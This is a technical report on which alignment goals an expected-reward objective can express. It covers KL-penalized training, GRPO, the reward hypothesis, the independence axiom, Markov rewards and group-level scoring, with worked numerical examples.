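# Alignment goals that expected reward cannot express, and how to optimize them

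## Background: output distributions and average scores

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behavior and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers commonly apply it to large language models after the models have learned to predict text. Much of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, therefore consists of choosing the scores. In the standard form, each output gets its own score, and training raises the average score.

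Many things people want fit this form. For example, a proof is right or wrong regardless of what else the model might have written. Other goals depend on many outputs taken together. If a model suggests the same baby name to every parent who asks, each suggestion may be good, and the problem is visible only across many answers. Honest frequencies, coverage of a population's views and keeping disasters rare are also goals of this kind. Working out mathematically whether an average score can express such a goal requires a little notation.

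### Three answers and their probabilities

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one according to those probabilities, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For each prompt, the model therefore gives every possible text a probability. Researchers call the rule that assigns these probabilities a policy, and the probabilities for one prompt are the policy's output distribution.

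Take a prompt with only three possible answers, A, B and C, which the model gives with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B are correct, like two different valid proofs of one theorem, and C is wrong. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

In general, E[r] is the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all outputs y, where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to y and r(y) is the score of y. The scores do not depend on the probabilities, so A scores 1 whether the model always gives it or gives it once in a million tries. Moving 0.01 of probability from C to B therefore adds exactly 0.01 to E[r], regardless of the rest of the distribution.

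In this report, a goal is any function that assigns a value to a whole output distribution and so ranks policies. Expected reward is a simple example. Another is the probability that two independent samples produce both A and B, which for this model is 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. Under this second goal, the value of adding 0.01 to B's probability depends on A's probability.

Many distributions can also share the maximum expected reward. If A and B both score 1, then always giving A, always giving B, and any mixture of the two all have an expected reward of 1. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that whenever several outputs are correct, infinitely many distributions are optimal. But even a small difference in scores can leave only one optimal policy. If a grader gives A 1 and B 0.99, that policy is to always give A.

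### How the scores reach the model

In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) reduce the various algorithms for reinforcement learning on language models to four steps. The developer draws prompts from a collection, has the model write a set of responses to each, gets people or a program to label the responses good or bad, and fine-tunes the model on the labeled responses. Training therefore has nothing to reinforce when neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

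*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes two main sources of the labels. For tasks such as summarizing or writing poetry, human raters compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these comparisons. It gives each answer a score, and the predicted chance that a rater chooses one answer over the other grows with the difference between the two scores. For mathematics and code, a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run a set of tests, and the reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails.

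The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often about eight. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely. Suppose a group of ten contains A five times, B three times and C twice, where A and B are correct and score 1, and C is wrong and scores 0. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct answer gets (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.8)/0.4 = −2. An older method, PPO, typically trains a second network to predict the average score. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

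Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training maximizes, as Davis and Recht worked out for rewards of 1 and 0. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this type, uses the raw reward and maximizes the probability of a correct answer, which is the expected reward. GRPO approximately maximizes the arcsine of the square root of that probability. On a single prompt, the two objectives rank policies identically, because the arcsine rises whenever the probability does. Over many prompts, they can differ. In the idealized version of GRPO, a small gain in accuracy counts about five times as much on a prompt the model already gets right 99% of the time as on one it gets right half the time. The average over prompts is then no longer an expected reward, even though every output received a reward of 1 or 0. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this rescaling to the plain probability, but they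 note that a model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would reach the same optimum under both.

### Tasks with many steps

A single answer to a single prompt counts as one action, even though the model writes it token by token. An agent that moves through a building or calls software tools takes many actions, and each one changes the situation that it faces next. For such tasks the occupancy measure takes the place of the output distribution. It records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, usually with later steps counting for less. In the notation of Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, it is

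η(s, a) = the sum over steps t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number such as 0.9.

A warehouse robot might face the same situation at every step and pick up an item with probability 0.7 or wait with probability 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so the occupancy measure is 7 for picking and 3 for waiting. If picking earns 1 and waiting earns 0, the expected total reward is 7 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 7, which is again a weighted sum, with occupancies in place of probabilities. Dividing each occupancy by the total for its state gives back the policy's probabilities, 7/10 and 3/10.

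Karwowski and colleagues explain that when there are finitely many states and actions, the achievable occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. On the three-answer prompt, for example, always giving A is a corner. Expected reward is a weighted sum over this solid, so it always reaches its maximum at some corner. At least one optimal policy is therefore deterministic, whatever the reward, although randomized policies may be optimal too.

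### The KL penalty

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) use the term "distribution collapse" for a language model that ends up always giving the same answer. They say that a badly chosen reward is not the cause. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, they argue, people would not want the model to generate only the highest-scoring text. Learned rewards add another problem, because a model can find outputs that the reward model overrates.

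The usual remedy ties the policy to the reference model, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then maximizes

E[r] − β × KL(policy, reference).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/ref(y)) over outputs drawn from the policy, where ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to y. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they become more different. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

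This problem has an exact solution. The best distribution, π*, is

π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof that Dymetman gives takes a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log π*(y) = log ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Substituting this into the definition of KL(π, π*) and rearranging shows that, for every policy π,

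E[r] − β × KL(π, ref) = β × log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The term β × log Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The left side is therefore largest exactly when π equals π*.

With the original model as the reference, the three-answer prompt gives these optima:

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
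| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.343 | 0.084 | 0.916 |
| 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.363 | 0.033 | 0.967 |
| 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |

A weaker penalty lowers the probability of C, but never to zero. A and B stay in the ratio 5 to 3 because equal rewards multiply their probabilities by the same factor. Among correct policies, which all have the same expected reward, the penalty therefore favors the one that keeps the reference model's proportions. Those proportions may not give the desired variety.

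The formula describes the best distribution, and real training can fall well short of it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest reward attainable at each KL distance for a safety task and a summarization task. PPO and GRPO stayed substantially below that limit. Drawing several outputs from the untrained model and keeping the highest-scoring one came close to it.

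### Why the penalized objective is not an expected reward

Korbak and colleagues show that folding the penalty into the score gives r(y) + β × log(ref(y)/π(y)). This score depends on the policy's own probability, π(y), so it can change even when the text does not. With β = 1, answer A scores 1 when the policy matches the reference model and about 0.31 once the policy always gives A.

No fixed scores could reproduce the penalized values of the following three policies. With β = 1, always giving A has a penalized value of 0.31, always giving B has −0.20, and tossing a fair coin between them has 0.74. Under any expected reward, the coin toss would have the average of the other two values, about 0.05. The most common objective in language-model alignment is therefore already a goal about the whole distribution. Dymetman notes that some developers drop the penalty because they consider it too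 conservative for long chains of reasoning. Their stated objective is then an average score again.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for this kind of training. They treat the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, which Bayes' rule combines into an updated belief, π*. They argue that the method works because it matches a target distribution. Maximizing reward without the penalty degrades the model, and a related method that matches a target without using reinforcement learning gets comparable results.

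The choice of frame changes what a designer should think about, but not the training updates. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) observe in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the gradient of the penalized objective already points toward π*. The reward, reference model and β together determine a target distribution, and the designer is responsible for that target whether or not anyone has written it down.

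### Working backwards from a target

The formula for the optimum also runs in reverse. Suppose the designer wants a particular distribution p that gives every output some probability, as the reference model does. Set the reward to

r(y) = β × log(p(y)/ref(y)).

Then exp(r(y)/β) is p(y)/ref(y). Multiplying by ref(y) gives p(y), so Z is 1 and the optimum is p itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states the general version, in which the reward may also include a constant for each prompt, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the optimum. The paper builds a training method on this relation. Human comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so the constant cancels and developers can fit the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

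Suppose the target probabilities for the three answers are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. With β = 1, the rewards are log 0.9 = −0.11 for A, log 1.5 = 0.41 for B and log 0.5 = −0.69 for C. A and B are equally correct but have different rewards, and A's is negative, because the rewards measure how far the reference model is from the target, not the quality of the answers. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same construction and describes such a reward as a correction, which is positive where the reference model gives an output too little probability and negative where it gives too much. Without the KL penalty, no fixed scores could single out this target, because the scores of all three answers would have to be equal, and then every distribution would tie.

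So almost any behavior is optimal for some reward, including behavior with variety or honest frequencies, but the recipe for that reward takes the target distribution p as an input. A designer can look up the reference model's probability for any text, but must get the target probability from somewhere else. Someone who wants "varied answers" or "very few disasters" knows only a property of the target distribution. Many distributions have that property, and training was supposed to find the best one.

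The resulting scores also depend on the reference model. If it gave the answers probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 instead, the same three rewards would lead to about 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11, and A and B would no longer have the intended balance. A target that gives C zero probability would need a reward of minus infinity, though a large enough negative reward can approximate it as closely as desired. The constructed reward makes p the best policy, but it ranks all other policies by their KL divergence from p, and the designer might rank them differently. That ranking matters because training usually stops short of the optimum.

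### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) found in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that it holds only for goals that satisfy certain consistency axioms. They also distinguish the agent's goals from its designer's, and alignment concerns the designer's. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) frame the case of a designer's goals in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* as a thought experiment with a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob.

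The log-ratio reward works if Alice can already write down the probabilities with which Bob should act, but usually she can't. For alignment, the hypothesis leaves open whether she can turn her goal into a fixed score for each output before anyone knows which distribution serves the goal best. She clearly can for correctness. For some other goals, including certain kinds of risk aversion, *The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that no single reward of the usual kind, which depends only on the current step, works.

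## The exact test for whether a goal is an expected reward

A designer who knows her goal but not the best distribution can still find out whether fixed scores could express it. She compares mixtures of policies with the policies that went into them. To mix policies π₁ and π₂, toss a coin that lands heads with probability p, then follow π₁ on heads and π₂ on tails. On a single prompt, the mixture gives each output the weighted average of its two probabilities. A goal F is an expected reward exactly when

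F(pπ₁ + (1 − p)π₂) = p × F(π₁) + (1 − p) × F(π₂)

for all pairs of policies and all p between 0 and 1. A goal with this property is linear.

An expected reward is linear because it is a weighted sum of probabilities, so averaging the probabilities averages the value. Conversely, any linear F is an expected reward. Every distribution is a mixture of policies that each always give one answer. The example model is 0.5 of "always A", 0.3 of "always B" and 0.2 of "always C", so if F is linear, the model's value must be 0.5 × F(always A) + 0.3 × F(always B) + 0.2 × F(always C). This is an expected reward in which each answer's score is the value of always giving it.

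So there is only one candidate for the scores, and the designer can check it. For example, the goal might be the probability that two independent samples produce both A and B. Always giving A, always giving B and always giving C each have a value of 0, so all three scores would have to be 0. But an even split of A and B has a value of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, not 0, so this goal is not an expected reward.

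In a task with many steps, the coin toss happens once, at the start, and the agent follows the chosen policy to the end. The mixture's occupancy measure is the weighted average of the two policies' occupancy measures, so the test is the same as for a single answer. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies goals that are curved functions of the occupancy measure.

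### The independence axiom

The equation is slightly too strict, because training only requires a ranking of policies. Squared accuracy doesn't satisfy the equation, since always giving A has a value of 1, always giving C has a value of 0, and an even mixture of them has a value of 0.25 instead of 0.5. But squaring accuracy doesn't change how policies rank, so plain accuracy can serve as the reward. The test should therefore be whether the goal ranks policies in the same order as some linear goal.

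John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered this question in the 1940s for rankings of lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, so a policy on a single prompt is a lottery over answers. They showed that a ranking comes from an expected score if and only if it satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N.
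- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves L's mixture at least as good as M's.

In Bowling and colleagues' example of independence, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a toss of the same coin between a banana and chocolate. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives the usual reason. Suppose the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it landed on chocolate, the choice makes no difference, and if it didn't, the apple is better.

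A designer might consider A and B equally good but prefer an even split of the two to always giving either one. If "always A" and "always B" are equally good, independence requires that they remain equally good after each is mixed half and half with "always B". The first mixture is the even split and the second is still "always B", so the even split must be exactly as good as always giving B, which contradicts the designer's preference. In terms of scores, ranking A and B equal forces r(A) = r(B), so any mixture of them has the same average score.

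Weakening independence to betweenness would still rule out the preference for an even split. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay that argues for dropping independence, describes betweenness as the condition that if two lotteries are equally good, any mixture of them is just as good.

### Three meanings of "a reward expresses the goal"

A reward can express a goal in any of these senses:

- **Same ranking.** The reward puts all policies in the same order as the goal.
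- **Same optima.** The reward and the goal have exactly the same best policies.
- **Inclusion.** The policy that the designer wants is one of the reward's best policies.

It is nearly useless to require only that the wanted policy be among the optimal ones, because scoring every answer 0 makes every policy optimal. Giving answers A and B a score of 1 and the wrong answer, C, a score of 0 is more useful because it rules out C, but a designer who wanted an even split between A and B may still get a model that always gives A.

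If an objective has the same optimal policy as the goal, training that reaches the optimum produces the right policy, but the result of training that stops earlier depends on how the objective ranks the other policies. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives and counts one as expressing another only if it can reproduce every policy ranking the other can express. A main reason it gives is that, where finding an optimal policy is infeasible, an objective with the right ranking is more likely to provide a useful training signal than one with only the right optimum.

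A goal about consistency shows the difference. Suppose a company wants customers who ask the same question to get the same answer, and slightly prefers answer A to answer B. It scores a policy by drawing two answers independently and giving 1 if both are A, 0.9 if both are B, and 0 otherwise. If the policy gives A with probability a and B with probability b, its expected score is a² + 0.9b². The only best policy is to always give A, which is also the only best policy under a reward of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for a third answer, C.

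But if a model starts out always giving B and training stops when it gives A half the time, its expected reward rises from 0.9 to 0.95 while its value to the company falls from 0.9 to 0.475, because half of the pairs of customers now get different answers. No other fixed reward would match the company's ranking either. The company ranks the even split below both always giving A and always giving B, but the split's expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot be lower than both.

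### Why a fixed reward never requires randomness

Some deterministic policy always maximizes expected reward. Any randomized policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its expected reward is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them must do at least as well.

The same reasoning gives every set of best policies that a fixed reward can have. If a randomized policy is optimal, every answer it gives must have the top score, because otherwise it could gain by moving probability to a better answer. Every other mixture of those answers is then optimal too, so the best policies are all the distributions over the top-scoring answers. With three answers, there are seven such sets, because the top score may belong to any single answer, any pair, or all three. No fixed reward can make the even split of A and B the only best policy.

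Zahavy and colleagues prove a general version in their Lemma 1, which states that for some decision problems and convex costs, no fixed reward has the same set of best policies. (Minimizing a convex cost is the same as maximizing a concave goal.) Their example is entropy, the sum of −π(y) × log π(y) over all outputs, which measures how spread out a distribution is. On the three-answer prompt, entropy is 0 for any deterministic policy and highest, at log 3 or about 1.10, when each answer has probability 1/3. Any fixed reward has at least one deterministic policy among its best, but no deterministic policy maximizes entropy here, so no fixed reward can have the same set of best policies.

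The lemma rules out a reward with exactly the same optimal policies as the goal, but not a reward whose optimal policies include the goal's along with others. Zahavy and colleagues stress that even the reward corresponding to the solution does not, in general, let a designer recover the wanted policy, so their method changes the reward during training.

### Sorting goals by curvature

How a goal values mixtures largely determines which senses of "express" are available.

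A goal is strictly concave if a mixture of two different policies is always worth more than the weighted average of the two. Such a goal has exactly one best policy, since a mixture of two best policies would be better still. Take accuracy plus half the probability that two independent samples differ:

F = a + b + ½ × (1 − a² − b² − c²),

where c is the probability of C. The example model has a value of 0.8 + ½ × 0.62 = 1.11. Always giving A or always giving B is worth 1, and the even split is worth 1.25, which is the maximum. Since that policy is random, no fixed reward singles it out. The expected reward with a KL penalty is strictly concave as well.

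But the optimum of a strictly concave goal is not always random. If A contributed 3 points to F instead of 1, the gain in variety would not make up for giving A less often, so always giving A would be best. A fixed reward could then have the same optimum as F, but still not the same ranking.

With a convex goal, a mixture is worth at most the weighted average of its parts, so the corner argument applies unchanged and some deterministic policy is best. When there is only one best policy, the designer can score its answer 1 and everything else 0. The company's consistency goal is of this kind. When several policies tie for best, there may be no reward that only the best policies maximize. If the company had no preference between A and B, its goal would be a² + b², and always giving A and always giving B would both be best, at 1. Any reward that makes both optimal also makes a coin toss between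 them optimal, but the coin toss is worth only 0.5.

Many goals are neither concave nor convex, such as the probability that two samples contain both A and B. Mixing "always A" and "always B" equally raises this probability from 0 to 0.5. Mixing the result equally with "always C" lowers it to 0.125, which is below 0.25, the average of 0.5 and 0.

| Goal | Curvature | Always A | Always B | Even split | What a fixed reward can match |
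|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ranking and optima |
| Accuracy plus half the chance that two samples differ | Strictly concave | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | Inclusion only |
| Agreement between two samples, A slightly preferred | Convex | 1 | 0.9 | 0.475 | Optima, not ranking |
| Both A and B in two samples | Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Inclusion only |

### Rewards that depend only on the current step

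For agents that take many steps, the reward is usually also restricted to be Markov, which means that it depends only on the latest state, action and next state. Abel and colleagues studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Their simplest example has two states, each of which Bob passes through once, and two actions. The task is to take a different action in each state. Policy 12 takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and policies 11, 21 and 22 are named the same way. Policies 12 and 21 are acceptable, and 11 and 22 are not. Together, 12 and 21 take each action once in each state, and so do 11 and 22, so the two pairs have the same total reward. If 12 and 21 both have the highest possible reward, so must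 11 and 22. A coin toss between the acceptable policies also has the same occupancy measure as a coin toss between the unacceptable ones, so any Markov reward gives both the same expected reward. Markov rewards cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid for a similar reason.

Whether a suitable reward exists also depends on how exactly it has to fit the task. If only 22 is unacceptable, Alice can give 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. Policies 11, 12, 21 and 22 then earn 2, 1, 1 and 0, so all three acceptable policies beat 22. But she can't give those three the same total without giving 22 that total too.

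For a fully known environment with finitely many states and actions, Abel and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists. They ran one of them on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could express only some of the sets, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. Their analysis covers only deterministic policies, so it doesn't address goals that require randomness.

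Bowling and colleagues found the exact conditions. They start with rankings of lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms guarantee a score u for each complete history. To turn it into a reward for each step, the designer can simply pay the change in u, but that payment may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a Markov reward, a fifth axiom is necessary. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their scores by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. With all five axioms, and only then, there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

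u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

The task of taking different actions violates the fifth axiom. Under that axiom, an earlier step may shrink the difference in value between two continuations but cannot reverse it. In this task, after action 1, continuing with action 2 is better than continuing with action 1, but after action 2 it is worse.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) concludes that a goal written as a Markov reward must satisfy all five axioms. One of them, completeness, excludes values that people consider incomparable, such as happiness and justice.

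For language models, the fifth axiom is the lesser obstacle. A grader who reads a whole answer, or the whole log of an agent's actions, sees the history and can give a reward of 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they are the same. The preference for an even split of A and B is harder to reward, because the grader can't tell from a single run whether the model would answer differently in another.

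A risk-averse goal can face both obstacles. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to add 0 or 1. Its goal is the mean total minus a penalty for variance. If the penalty is large, the best policy is to add whatever brings the total to 1, which requires remembering the first amount. They trace the failure to the fifth axiom and note that adding the first amount to the state overcomes it. A fixed reward can then lead to the best policy, but it still does not reproduce the goal's ranking. If the penalty is 4 times the variance, a certain total is worth its own value, while an even chance of 1 or 2 is worth 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. The goal therefore ranks 2 above 1 but ranks 1 above a coin toss between the two, which violates independence.

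### Should a goal satisfy independence?

If rationality required independence, preferring an even split would be a mistake, and a designer could ignore that preference. The best-known case against the axiom comes from ethics. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin, even though giving the kidney to Ann would be just as good as giving it to Bob. This preference has the same form as preferring an even split of A and B.

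The economist Peter Diamond used such a case in 1967 against John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, which assumes that social choices obey the axioms of expected utility. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* gives a numerical version. The kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it, so giving it to Ann produces a total of 1, and so does giving it to Bob. A coin toss gives each of them an expected value of ½, which also totals 1, so the fairness of the toss adds nothing. Mark Machina later used a similar example, and *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows more generally that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances are inconsistent with the axiom.

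Defenders of independence can ask what the hospital should do once the coin favors Ann. It can give her the kidney or toss again, and it has already judged a toss better than simply giving her the kidney. If only future possibilities count, it should toss again, and keep tossing forever. The economist Peter Hammond turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem in 1988. As *On The Independence Axiom* recounts it, an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and judges each choice only by what can still happen. An agent that violates independence and abandons its plans may pay to switch from one plan to another and then pay again to switch back.

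Machina replied that the argument begs the question. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), he held that judging choices only by what can still happen is a version, applied over time, of the assumption that critics of expected utility reject. The hospital can reasonably consider that Bob has had his chance. The philosopher Edward McClennen likewise defended "resolute choice", which means choosing the best overall plan and sticking to it. The dispute continues. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) has a chapter arguing against resolute choice, while Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that rational agents, including AI systems, need not follow expected utility theory.

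The argument from switching has little force against a designer who ranks policies before deployment. A model that draws A or B with fixed probabilities and automatically returns the result doesn't switch after the draw, so nobody can charge it for switching.

Another defense keeps the axiom but changes how outcomes are described. The philosopher John Broome proposed that if a fair procedure matters, the description should include it. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the kidney without a toss" are then different outcomes, and the first can have a higher score, so preferring a coin toss no longer violates independence.

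Redescribing outcomes may leave the axiom unable to rule anything out. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) examine the strategy in three other famous puzzles. In the Allais paradox, for example, its defenders distinguish winning nothing with regret from winning nothing without it. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained that after such redescriptions, "no longer is zero the same as zero". To guard against this, Broome separates outcomes only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Baccelli and Mongin object, following James Dreier, that a reason that could justify someone's choice may not be that person's actual reason. They do not reject every redescription, but they find that the usual ones save the axioms only by leaving them nothing to apply to.

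To value the even split with a reward, the designer would have to count the answer A as a different outcome depending on whether the model gives it half the time or always. The text is the same in both cases, so the score would have to depend on the policy's probabilities and would no longer be fixed. If scores can depend on the policy, any goal can be written as an average score, because the designer can give every answer the score F(π), the value of the whole policy.

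Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, accept the preference for the coin toss and explain it by treating chances as goods in themselves. If a 50% chance of a kidney is worth more than half as much as a certain kidney, two such chances are worth more than one certainty. For example, if a chance p were worth √p, the goal would be concave, and the coin toss would be worth √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to either patient. Not every departure from expected utility favors the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson show that if Ann and Bob are averse to risk and each values a chance p at p², the toss is worth only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is less than 1. They add that if people differ in how they value chances, the best lottery may not give them equal chances.

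In the kidney case, fairness depends on the chances themselves, because the hospital allocates only one kidney and who receives it doesn't show whether Bob had a half chance. Variety in a model's answers, by contrast, can usually be observed, for example by reading a thousand suggested baby names and checking whether they repeat. Treating the whole batch as the outcome is also a redescription, but it adds only facts that a grader can observe, so the scores can stay fixed.

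## When scoring several outputs together makes the goal an expected reward

Whether a goal is an expected reward depends on what counts as one output. When each answer is scored alone, the chance that two independent draws from a policy differ fails the mixture test, as does the chance of drawing both A and B. But a grader who sees both draws can score the pair 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. The example model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the draws match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and the average score is 0.62. Each pair's score is fixed, so the goal is an expected reward on pairs.

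The goal now passes the mixture test, as long as the test mixes distributions over pairs. If a single coin toss decides whether both draws come from "always A" or both from "always B", the draws always match, so the mixture is worth 0, which is the average of the two policies' values. A policy that splits evenly between A and B is worth 0.5 because it tosses, in effect, a new coin for each draw, so the draws differ half the time.

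A fixed reward on pairs of answers can make a random policy optimal. If the model could choose both answers together, it could always give A first and B second and earn the full score of 1. But the policy draws each answer independently, so it can't coordinate them. The best policy gives each of the three answers with probability 1/3, which makes the two draws differ two times out of three.

### The degree of a goal

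The same construction works for any goal that is a polynomial in the probabilities. If the model draws n answers independently, the probability of a particular sequence is a product of n probabilities. The expected score of the group is the sum of these products, each multiplied by the fixed score for its sequence, so it is a polynomial of degree at most n. Conversely, every term of a polynomial is a number times the probability of some sequence. If a, b and c are the probabilities of A, B and C, then a²b is the probability that three draws give A, A and B in that order, and the grader can give that sequence a score equal to the coefficient of a²b in the goal. For lower-degree terms, the grader scores only the first few draws.

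*Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) states that a function of the probabilities has an unbiased estimator from m draws, meaning a score whose average always equals the function, if and only if the function is a polynomial of degree at most m. *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017) proves that a polynomial with d factors in every term generally needs at least d draws. The exceptions are polynomials that simplify because probabilities add up to 1. For example, if a, b and c are the probabilities of all the possible outcomes, then a² + ab + ac equals a(a + b + c), which simplifies to a.

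| Goal | Formula for the three answers | Degree | Score for a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | a + b | 1 | 1 if the answer is correct |
| Two draws differ | 1 − a² − b² − c² | 2 | 1 if the two answers differ |
| Variance of correctness | (a + b) × c | 2 | ½ if exactly one of two answers is correct |
| At least one of k draws is correct (pass@k) | 1 − cᵏ | k | 1 if any answer is correct |
| Entropy | −a log a − b log b − c log c | None | None |

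Scoring runs in pairs also turns the risk-averse goal of Bowling and colleagues, the mean total minus 4 times the variance, into an expected reward. Variance is half the average squared difference between two independent totals, so the grader can score two runs with totals t₁ and t₂ as (t₁ + t₂)/2 − 2 × (t₁ − t₂)². If each total is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the squared difference averages 0.5 and the score averages 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. This equals the mean minus 4 times the variance, 1.5 − 4 × 0.25.

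A group can be larger than the degree, which makes the estimate less noisy. Suppose ten draws contain A five times, B three times and C twice. They form 45 pairs, of which 5 × 3 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 31 differ, so the estimate is 31/45, or about 0.69. Over many groups of ten, it averages exactly 0.62. The more obvious method, putting the observed frequencies into 1 − a² − b² − c², gives 0.62 for this group but averages only 0.56, because it in effect also compares each draw with itself.

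In principle, training needs no new theory, because the developer can treat the whole group as one output, whose probability is the product of its members' probabilities, and reinforce groups that score well. GRPO already samples groups, although its standard form scores each member separately. Training on group scores is harder because a group's score is weak evidence about any single member. If a group of eight answers scores well whenever at least one is correct, and only one is, a naive method reinforces the seven wrong answers along with the right one. It can distinguish the answers that helped only by averaging over many groups.

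### Quadratic utility in decision theory

The economists Chew, Epstein and Segal arrived at goals of degree 2 in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* (1991) while looking for a theory of choice that fits how people treat lotteries. Experiments had found violations of independence and of the weaker betweenness condition. In 1976, for example, Coombs and Huang found violations of betweenness in 45% of cases, and in 59% of those violations, people preferred a mixture to the equally good lotteries in it.

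The utility function that Chew and colleagues study is

V = the sum over all pairs of outcomes i and j of φ(i, j) × pᵢ × pⱼ,

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. This is the expected score of two independent draws, with φ as the score. If φ is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, V is ordinary expected utility. If φ is the larger of the two, V is the expected value of the better of two draws.

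Chew and colleagues replace betweenness with an axiom called mixture symmetry. In its simplest form, it says that if two lotteries are equally good, mixing them 70–30 is exactly as good as mixing them 30–70, though either mixture may be better or worse than the original lotteries. The chance that two draws differ has this property. For example, "always A" and "always B" are both worth 0, and both mixtures are worth 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. They also prove a result for lotteries over amounts of money. If someone's preferences satisfy continuity, and the person prefers more money to less and always prefers a mixture of two equally good lotteries to either one, then the person obeys mixture symmetry exactly when some quadratic V represents their ranking.

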